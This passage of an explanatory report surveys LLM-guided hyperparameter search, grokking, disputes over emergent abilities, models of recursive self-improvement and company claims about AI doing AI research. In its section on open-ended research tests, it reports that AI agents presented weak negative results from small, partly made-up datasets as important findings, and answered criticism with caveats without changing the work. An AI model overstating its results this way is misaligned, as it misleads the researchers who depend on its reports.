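Sara finished slightly ahead of Ax on all three datasets. Its lead was larger early in the search, because a description of the problem let it start with reasonable settings. LLAMBO also started well but fell behind on Dionis.

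The surrogate became more important as the search went on. In simulated chemistry problems, LLAMBO used prior knowledge of the reactions to find good conditions quickly, but then stopped improving well short of the best yield. Ax improved steadily but slowly. Sara started fast and kept improving. The researchers had based the simulations on well-known reactions, which probably favored the language models.

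On mathematical test functions without any description, Sara with Opus performed about as well as Ax, while LLAMBO and Centaur were usually much worse. These functions are an imperfect test of language models, because an agent without the surrogate sometimes recognized a famous function from its results and used prior knowledge of it, even though the researchers had renamed the variables and moved the best answers. On randomly generated functions with 12 or 16 variables, which no model could have seen before, access to the surrogate gave a clear advantage.

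Centaur's poor results conflict with its success in the test by Ferreira and colleagues. Brunzema and colleagues suggest that it adapts slowly because CMA-ES runs several trials before the language model takes part. That would matter less in a search of about 300 trials. Centaur's settings may also have been poorly suited to the new problems. Each hybrid did best in the paper that introduced it, as often happens in comparisons of optimizers. An independent test that tuned both equally could show which is better.

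Sara works only with a defined set of variables. It can change their ranges or take on a new goal, but its surrogate can't yet compare arbitrary code edits. Its success is therefore good evidence that combining agents with search algorithms works within a defined search space, but not good evidence of how well the combination would invent new architectures.

### The comparison with people that is still missing

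Search algorithms are the safest choice when the search space is fixed and there is time for hundreds of trials. They keep track of many results and can find combinations of settings that a person or an agent would miss by changing one at a time. Language models are most helpful for suggesting sensible values at the start and for occasional advice later.

Agents and people have the advantage over search algorithms when a better result requires changing the search space. DeepMind's researchers rewrote AlphaGo's formula, and Wijaya's agents replaced parts of a transformer. An algorithm such as TPE can make changes like these only if somebody has already included them as options. Agents have become better at this work with newer models, as Fable 5's results in the nanoGPT contest also suggest. However, the changes in these tests mostly applied known ideas and produced gains of a few percent.

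The comparison between agents and people is much less certain. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) claims that its agent, which also stops unpromising runs early, outperformed human experts at training nanochat on a single chip. The strength of this claim depends on how much time and compute the experts had, and whether they had the same goal. The nanoGPT records show what people can achieve, but not how many experiments they ran.

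In a fair test, several experienced people would get the same script, chip and 24 hours of training time that Ferreira and colleagues gave each method. Some would work alone and others could use TPE, since experts normally use such programs. The organizers would record working hours and the cost of running language models, and retrain every final model with new seeds. They would also train the winning designs for much longer, because a person might reject a change that helps in a five-minute run but is likely to fail in a full-sized one, and a five-minute score would not reflect that judgment.

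## Laboratory studies of sudden change in training and scaling

A five-minute trial is useful only if a model's early results predict its later ones, and in some small networks they don't. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 weights on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 60 + 50 is 13, because 110 − 97 = 13. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to infer how the numbers were related from the equations alone.

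In the best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of all division problems modulo 97 and tested it on the rest. Within 1,000 steps it answered almost every training problem correctly, but it had only memorized them. On the unseen problems it improved very little for about 100,000 steps, and then its accuracy rose to almost 100 percent by around the millionth step. They named this delayed generalization grokking.

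The improvement may have taken up to nine tenths of the steps in the run, even though it looks sudden on a graph with a logarithmic time axis.

The delay was long partly because the researchers switched off weight decay in this run to show how late generalization can begin. On another task, combining permutations of five objects, the network needed less than half as much data with weight decay as with most other changes to training. It generalized in the time available only when the learning rate was within a roughly tenfold range.

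The amount of data also had a strong effect. When the training set held 25 to 30 percent of the equations, removing another 1 percent made the typical wait 40 to 50 percent longer, so five such cuts would make it five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, accuracy on training and test problems rose together.

Hyperparameters can determine whether an ability appears before the compute runs out. A search that abandons poor runs early, as Hyperband does, would discard a network that was going to grok later.

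### What changed inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network calculates its answers. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, with strong weight decay. Test accuracy stayed low at first and approached 100 percent after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

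The trained network adds numbers by rotation. It represents each number as an angle, combines the angles of a and b with trigonometric identities, and gives every candidate answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

Each cosine equals 1 at the correct answer. A single frequency k would not be enough. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, almost one full turn. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores only about 1.4. Removing any one of these frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five frequencies lowered it by 70 percent.

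They then went back through the training run with two new measures. Restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies, so it shows how well the rotation method works alone. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and tests the network on its training problems, which shows how much it still relies on memory. Together with the size of the weights, these measures divide the run into three phases:

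| Epochs | Results on unseen problems | Changes inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Poor | The network memorizes the training problems |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still poor | The rotation circuit forms and gradually replaces memorized answers |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Improve suddenly | Weight decay removes what remains of the memorized solution |

Weight decay favors the rotation circuit because it solves the problems with smaller weights than memorization does. Test results improved only in the last phase, presumably because the memorized solution had been interfering with answers to unseen problems. The jump therefore followed about 8,000 epochs of gradual change.

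Nanda and colleagues' networks took much longer to generalize with less weight decay, and never did without any regularization. Yet Power and colleagues' division network generalized without weight decay, possibly because they usually calculated each training step from a random sample of the data, while Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set. Power and colleagues found that the noise from such sampling helps.

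In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute the delay in grokking to the overall size of the weights. A network with large weights can fit its training data perfectly, but it does well on new data only if its weights are in a middle range. A network that starts with weights that are too large therefore memorizes quickly but generalizes only after its weights shrink. Using this idea, the researchers produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Long delays thus seem to depend on particular training conditions and are not an unavoidable part of learning arithmetic.

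Hyperparameters can also affect which method a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which changing them led to a different circuit for the same additions. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a theory of how the frequencies arise from random starting weights and why generalization comes late. The theory covers two-layer networks, so it is far from explaining language models.

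### Abilities that appear with scale

A second line of research compares finished models of different sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They collected dozens of examples from published results, including these:

- **Three-digit addition and subtraction.** GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights and about 2 × 10²² FLOPs. LaMDA, a Google model, needed 68 billion weights and about 10²³ FLOPs.
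- **MMLU.** Models trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.
- **Word in Context, a test of word meaning.** The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance. Google's PaLM succeeded with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might explain its failure on Word in Context. PaLM later succeeded without the major architectural change they had proposed, so researchers can mistake insufficient scale for a flaw in the method.

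The design of the comparison makes gradual improvement hard to see. Each point on the graphs is a single model, and the MMLU results have a 30- to 50-fold gap in compute between failure and success, so even a steady rise across that gap would look like a step.

The thresholds also moved when developers changed factors other than scale. A PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3, both more than twice as large, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data and architecture could be responsible. Such improvements could therefore cause a jump on a particular test without any increase in scale.

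### The objection that the metric creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If the loss per piece of text is ℓ, the probability of a correct piece is e^(−ℓ). An answer with L pieces is entirely correct with a probability of about

accuracy ≈ (e^(−ℓ))^L = e^(−Lℓ)

Suppose the loss per digit halves three times as models grow, from 0.70 to 0.35, 0.175 and 0.0875. The chance of getting all five digits of an answer right rises from 3 percent to 17, 42 and 65 percent. Over the same range, the expected number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 1.5, 0.8 and 0.4. The smallest model looks incapable under exact-match scoring, although it gets about half the digits right.

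"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four models from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy seemed to jump with model size when answers were four or five digits long. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens needed correcting, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test problems, even the small models had some success. A small test can easily miss this, because a model that solves one problem in 1,000 has about a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on 100 problems.

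In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, more than 92 percent of the abilities previously listed as emergent appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. LaMDA's apparent jumps in performance on these tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities. Jumps could also be produced in image models by counting a reconstructed image as correct only if its error fell below a cutoff.

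Schaeffer and colleagues left open the possibility that language models can have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss improved on six BIG-Bench tasks while the usual scores stayed near chance. But they thought scoring only partly explained emergence, because it did not account for why the quality of intermediate steps rose above chance.

Later work challenged the objection on other grounds. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on MMLU and a similar Chinese test began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a threshold. The threshold remained when the researchers measured performance with the Brier score or the probability of the correct answer. However, this is a change in the rate of improvement, which need not involve a sudden jump.

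*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that jumps remain on several tasks, including modular arithmetic and some translation tasks, even with other metrics. It also criticizes the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to find candidate emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, which divides the total range of scores by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. If four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the changes are 5, 10 and 70 points. The median change is 10, so the formula gives 85 ÷ 10 = 8.5, far below the cutoff of 100 despite the 70-point jump.

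Another response was to look for jumps in continuous measures during training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found abrupt changes in several of these measures at once, including word length and vocabulary, and interpreted them as a real internal reorganization. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested. The choice of metric explains the observed jumps in multi-digit arithmetic well, but it doesn't explain every case.

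### Why long tasks amplify small gains

The same arithmetic applies to any task in which every step must succeed. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ:

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

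Raising per-step reliability from 90 to 99 percent lifts success on a 20-step task from 12 percent to 82, but it requires cutting the error rate by a factor of ten, which is more than tuning usually achieves. A smaller gain can still have a large effect on longer tasks. If tuning raises per-step reliability from 97 to 98 percent, success on a 100-step task rises from 5 percent to 13.

This jump is real for someone who needs the whole task done. A company that wants a working program gets little value from one with only 18 of its 20 parts correct, so counting correct parts would understate how much more useful the better model is. An all-or-nothing metric is therefore often closer to what users need, although a continuous metric is better for forecasting. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric depends partly on human preferences.

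The formula also helps explain why time horizons can grow so fast. If errors are independent and occur at a rate ε per step, the longest task a model can complete half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. Halving the error rate therefore doubles that length, so if the error rate halves at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially.

Real errors are seldom independent. Suppose a model succeeds at every step of half its tasks and at 80 percent of the steps in the other half. Its average reliability per step is 90 percent, and it completes about 51 percent of 20-step tasks, compared with 12 percent if every step had an independent 90 percent chance of success. An agent can also notice and fix mistakes. If errors are independent, correcting half of them raises reliability per step from 90 to 95 percent and success on 20-step tasks from 12 to 36 percent. Learning to check work could therefore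 cause a larger jump in success than a small improvement at each step would.

### Random seeds and emergence

Chance can also explain jumps between model sizes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each size, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

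At many sizes the results were bimodal, with one group of models mostly succeeding and another mostly failing. As size increased, the share of successful models grew and their average accuracy improved. Both changes were mostly gradual, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that successful training runs score 90 percent and failed runs score 5 percent, and that the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. The average score then rises steadily from 22 percent to 39, 56 and 73. The most common score is 5 percent at the first two sizes and 90 percent at the last two. A developer who trains one model at each size might see a sudden jump, or scores that go up and down, depending on luck.

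Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold in model size. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers or, in a separate test, at two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Runs still fell into two groups when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created the groups.

Training a large model hundreds of times is too expensive, so the researchers approximated this with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They gave the last attention layer and the output layer random weights, then trained each model further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 seeds for each mixture.

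When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, almost all the smaller models scored near zero. At a 10 percent share, they split into one group that stayed near zero and another that scored 25 percent or more. Above a 20 percent share, they all scored around 25 percent or higher. The larger models all reached that level with a share of only 10 percent. Random guessing on four-option questions also scores 25 percent, so the split mainly shows which models had relearned to answer in the required format. It is only indirect evidence about full training from scratch.

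The ordinary training loss did not split into two groups, so a developer who monitored only the loss would probably not notice the difference. Developers usually train each large model only once, which makes a sudden success hard to interpret because it could reflect greater capacity, a better recipe or a lucky seed. Better tuning might also make success more likely without improving the successful runs, and detecting that would require many seeds.

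### Many abrupt skills, one smooth curve

Scaling laws can be smooth even when models learn individual skills abruptly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that language consists of many separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a model either has or lacks each one. They rank the skills by how often text requires them and assume that the frequency of the kth skill is proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

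If each missing skill adds the same extra loss wherever text requires it, a model with the first n skills has

loss − minimum loss ∝ Σ k^(−(α+1)), over all k above n, ≈ n^(−α)/α

The loss follows a smooth power law, even though the model learns each skill in one step. If each skill takes up the same number of weights, doubling a model's size doubles the number of skills it can learn, n, so the loss falls with size at exponent α. The exponent for data is smaller, α/(α+1), because a model must see enough examples of each skill and the next skill is always rarer.

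With α = 0.083, only about one prediction in 22,000 requires the thousandth skill. A model that learns this skill could go from failing to succeeding on a task that depends on it, while its average loss barely changes. If a task depends on many skills of very different frequencies, performance improves gradually instead.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset to match these assumptions. Each of its 500 subtasks was to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones. Some subtasks were much more common than others. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from most to least common, and the average loss followed a power law. This confirms that the mechanism can work when the data has the assumed structure.

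The evidence from real language is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues examined seven open language models from the Pythia family, with between 19 million and 6.4 billion weights outside the input and output layers. On most pieces of text, the loss improved at several model sizes rather than at just one. They suggest that predicting such text depends on many skills, but acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They had only one run at each size, so even the sharp drops in loss could be random variation of the kind Zhao and colleagues later found.

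They also tried to identify skills in the smallest Pythia model by grouping 10,000 predictions that affected its weights in similar ways. Many groups were coherent, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. If the groups correspond to skills, their sizes should follow a power law in rank with an exponent of −1.083. The measured exponent was about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This result fits the theory, but the test is weak because any α from about 0.04 to 0.44 would also fit.

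*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the original model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. The paper proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which networks learn skills one after another, but does not claim that it fully describes scaling. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the original idea to derive a law that covers both model size and data. Under that law, repeating text can't teach a model rare skills that the text lacks.

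### From small networks to large models

Grokking applies least directly to language models. The arithmetic networks trained on the same few thousand examples thousands of times, and one compact circuit could solve the whole problem. Language models train on far more varied text and usually repeat it much less, so they have less opportunity to memorize it before generalizing. They also have many different abilities, and no single circuit would improve them all at once.

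Some larger systems show abrupt changes during training. Nanda and colleagues cite a study of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites similar findings in language models. In one, the ability to use earlier text jumped when attention heads that continue repeated patterns formed. In another, dividing the loss by type of example revealed sudden improvements that the average had hidden. But the paper notes that a jump on one task doesn't show whether the model learned one reusable skill or several partial ones.

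These findings make it plausible that large models also learn some skills abruptly while their average loss falls smoothly. They don't show that everything a model learns is discrete, and they provide no estimate of how often a useful ability will improve abruptly.

Measures that change more smoothly can help predict some jumps. If a task requires many correct steps, testers can measure reliability per step in small models, extrapolate it to larger ones and calculate their chance of completing the task. They need enough test problems to detect rare successes, and they must check whether errors at different steps are independent. The method fails if reliability per step itself changes abruptly.

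Forecasters can also extrapolate the training loss. If earlier models began to succeed below a certain loss, forecasters can use a scaling law to estimate how much compute the next model will need to reach that loss. This requires at least one earlier success to locate the threshold, and a new dataset or architecture could change it. For an ability no model has shown, Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating how often the training text would require it, but nobody has a reliable list of skills to count. Zhao and colleagues cite a more practical test, in which researchers train smaller models directly on a task and find that some abilities appear earlier.

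Nanda and colleagues' measures revealed the most about a hidden change, but they are hard to use for forecasting. To calculate them, the researchers had to know which five frequencies the finished network used, and they say they can't predict when a jump will happen. A forecaster would need to recognize a useful circuit before it affected the test results, without seeing the finished model.

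## Models and company reports of AI improving AI

A hidden change inside one network can make one ability appear suddenly, but a jump in AI as a whole would need a broader cause. The most discussed candidate is a feedback loop in which AI systems do the tuning and research that improve them. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Economists who have since studied the question are less certain, because improvements also become harder to find.

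### The returns to software research

Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be software efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much compute to reach the same capability, and let R be research effort. Then

improvement in A per year ∝ R^λ × A^(1 − β)

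The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as A rises. The ratio λ/β, written r, is the returns to software research. Each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles efficiency if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2.

While people do the research, efficiency keeps growing at a steady rate only if research effort also keeps growing. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling A gives the company the equivalent of twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. In the simplest case, where β is 1 and λ equals r, efficiency improves by an amount proportional to A^r each year. Its growth rate is then proportional to A^(r−1), so

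doubling time ∝ A^(1−r)

The table shows what this implies if the first doubling takes six months:

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 15 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.3 | 0.81 | 2.3 years |

With r at 0.7, progress continues but slows down. With r at 1.3, each doubling takes about 0.81 times as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, times as long as the first. All further doublings would therefore fit into less than three years. Other versions of the model give different ratios. For example, if efficiency depends directly on all past effort, the ratio is 1.35 with r at 0.7 and 0.85 with r at 1.3, but the threshold is still r = 1.

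The formula produces an infinite number of doublings by a fixed date, but nobody expects that to happen. No software can make a chip do an unlimited amount of useful work, so r must eventually fall below 1. Delays would limit progress sooner. If a training run takes three months, a company can't use the new system to design its successor until the run ends, and it also needs time to test the system.

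Progress could also stall because AI improves only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold, and making it a hundred times as efficient raises it 1.98-fold. Overall efficiency can never more than double, because the other process still needs the same amount of compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of imbalance to cause "growth spurts" in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

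If r is below 1, the acceleration would not sustain itself, but automation could still bring a large and very disruptive burst of progress. Forethought guesses that once AI systems alone can do as much research as people alone, the two together might do ten times as much as people alone. If research effort rose tenfold and r were 0.7, software would at first improve about five times as fast. Each doubling of efficiency would take longer than the last, but under the formula progress would not slow to its old pace until efficiency had grown about 200-fold.

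### How uncertain r is

When software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. Researchers know neither rate well. Epoch AI reports that published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1 and have wide margins of error.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They base the figure for research effort on staff numbers at leading companies, which have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year. These assumptions give an r of ln 3/ln 3, or 1, exactly on the threshold. With Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year for software, r would be ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1. Epoch AI's 80 percent range for software progress, from twofold to fiftyfold a year, would put r between 0.6 and 3.6.

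Research effort is just as hard to measure. It includes spending on salaries, experiments and running AI systems that help with research, and companies don't publish the amount for each. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. So total research effort may recently have grown much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the estimate of r. The calculation also assumes that effort by AI systems will have the same effect as effort by people, which nobody can check against historical data.

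### Whether compute would hold research back

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and that experiments and other development used the rest. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no extra chips, most of the researchers might have to wait to run experiments.

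One reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments every year. AI researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully, as the better agents did in the nanoGPT contest. But checking whether an idea still works in a training run of 10²⁶ FLOPs takes 10²⁶ FLOPs, however efficient the software has become.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to learn more, which is for companies to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

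Growth in training compute may matter even more. The largest gains in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction depended on scale, so they grew as developers trained with more compute every year. A feedback loop on a fixed number of chips would lose this source of progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) acknowledges that software might improve only half as fast with training compute held constant, which would halve r. An estimate of 1.3 would fall to 0.65, and each doubling would take 1.27 times as long as the last. Even the estimate of 2.1 would fall to 1.05, barely above the threshold.

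Developers might avoid this limit by finding methods that work much better with the compute they already have, through either a few large innovations or many small ones. Epoch AI's reviewer suspects that such methods are hard to find, because otherwise people would probably have found them already. He considers extreme acceleration unlikely but puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year at about 15 percent.

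Companies could also buy more chips. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute and data, which produce better AI. Together, this economic loop and the research loop could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. The economic loop is slower because companies have to build data centers and find power for them. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

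### Whether data would run short

Forethought's essay is mainly about data. Developers have trained language models on more text every year, and they can't do so forever. Forethought argues that a software feedback loop doesn't require ever more data, because better software can reach the same capability with less compute and less data. Researchers can also use the same dataset in many experiments.

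Data quality is a bigger problem. Developers now build training tasks from human-written software and pay experts to demonstrate their work. Once AI surpasses the best people at research, it can no longer learn much by copying them. It would have to produce better examples than any that exist, perhaps by spending a long time on each problem and then training on the results. Forethought thinks this is possible but slower.

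It also describes a "paradigm tax". Today's language models understand the transformer partly because people have written many tutorials, discussions and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it. An AI that still needs many examples to learn might then be worse at research with its own inventions than with the old methods. It could write the missing material, but that would take time and compute.

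Forethought argues that these problems would slow every step by about the same proportion, so progress would still accelerate. If every doubling in the example with r at 1.3 took 50 percent longer, the whole series would also take 50 percent longer, but each doubling would still take 0.81 times as long as the last. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

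The conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If good data became harder to produce, and the handicap grew by 25 percent with each doubling, the ratio would rise from 0.81 to about 1.02 and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant handicap, but no measurements. It also accepts that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there are plenty of examples of code but few of good judgment about what to study.

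Automated research could even be good at improving training data. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, points out that many past improvements in data are easy to test automatically. An agent can apply a new filter to a dataset, train a small model on the result, measure its performance and try again. In the September 2026 experiment described earlier, better data accounted for more of the gain than better recipes, so AI might speed up an important kind of progress.

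Mohri and colleagues' results suggest that tests on small models could still lead an agent to choose the wrong filter. The supply of text to filter is also limited. Building new training tasks may offer more room for improvement, and Epoch AI suggests that better tasks might sustain an intelligence explosion by themselves.

### What the companies report

In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and no outsider has checked them.

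The share of work that Claude leads has risen steeply, but it doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be smaller, because Claude's work takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead.

Anthropic reports that Claude's speed-up on a test of optimizing training code rose from about 3-fold to 52-fold in a year. This shows rapid improvement at a useful task, but the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that engineers could make a hasty first version about 20 times as fast, but might gain only about threefold after many months of work on it. A 52-fold speed-up therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic could train its next model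 with a fiftieth of the compute.

Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company found that human code review had become the constraint. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which states that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time.

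The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Public measures are consistent with this, as the capabilities index has shown no second acceleration since 2024.

AI can make researchers much more productive while the pace of progress stays fairly steady. In the earlier system card for Claude Mythos Preview, staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If people therefore contribute a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises the total by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Some of that increase would only offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

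### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a one-point rise corresponds to roughly 15 percent more software efficiency. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself when the same rise also increases research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

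To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If it now makes them four times as productive, the gain averages about 9 percent per point. Even this gain is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

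The result is sensitive to the assumed rate of software progress. In the table below, loop strength is r × 6.5 × the logarithm of the productivity gain ÷ 16, where 6.5 is the number of index points gained when software efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). The loop sustains itself if its strength is above 1. The lower productivity figures come from a METR survey in which technical workers estimated their own gains at 1.4- to 2-fold.

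| Gain in research effort over 16 points | Gain per point | Loop strength if software improves threefold a year | If tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 1.6-fold (staff productivity up fourfold, with people a third of research effort) | 3% | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favorable combination of assumptions passes the threshold: Epoch AI's fast estimate of software progress is correct, staff are not overestimating their productivity, and a shortage of experimental compute does not reduce the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion is therefore fairly robust as a description of the past two years.

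The average could still hide a recent change. If the first eight of the 16 points raised productivity by only 20 percent, the last eight must have raised it 3.3-fold to produce the fourfold total, which is about as much per point as the threshold requires.

A separate calculation suggests that the threshold is not close. Cunningham and colleagues derive from older studies that a one-point gain in capability is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. If so, running AI researchers would have to account for about half of all research spending before the loop could sustain itself, even with the most favorable figure. Companies don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

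They also consider a narrow acceleration. AI might become much better at tasks where a computer can check the result, such as speeding up training code, but improve more slowly at work that is hard to score. Software efficiency could then accelerate while the effects on the rest of the economy lagged.

### Research that a program can't score

Most tests of AI research use a fixed score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions without one. It used the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so the agents could not find the answers online. An agent got each question but not the paper. The researchers who wrote the paper, who had spent months on the same problem, then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

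Each agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for running the language model, and additional compute for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents understood the questions and proposed directions similar to those the authors had taken. They tested these ideas on small datasets, some of which they had made up, and presented weak negative results as important findings. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They also spent less than half of their budget for running the language model, even though their papers did not meet their own standards.

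The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have favored their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the papers were too poor for such bias to change the verdict, and they have released what material they can so that others can check. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Agents improved rapidly in the nanoGPT contest, so these weaknesses may not last.

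The test is still important evidence about feedback. In the standard model, doubling software efficiency is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers, whatever they work on. Agents that are good at engineering but poor at choosing and revising research questions would fit this assumption badly, because they could greatly speed up tuning and data filtering while leaving people to find the ideas that open up new options.

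### Byrnes's route through a new paradigm

Byrnes expects a jump to come from another kind of AI, which he thinks will eventually replace language models. It wouldn't depend on a large stock of training data and would need very little compute to reach human-level ability, so researchers could train complete systems quickly and cheaply instead of waiting months for one large run. He expects superintelligence to arrive suddenly after such a change, even if AI has done little to speed up the research beforehand.

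This argument depends on how soon people get close to the best version of a new method. Byrnes describes two views. One, which he loosely associates with Christiano, is that people in machine learning quickly approach the highest efficiency that their data and hardware allow. The other is that a method allows a huge number of improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude.

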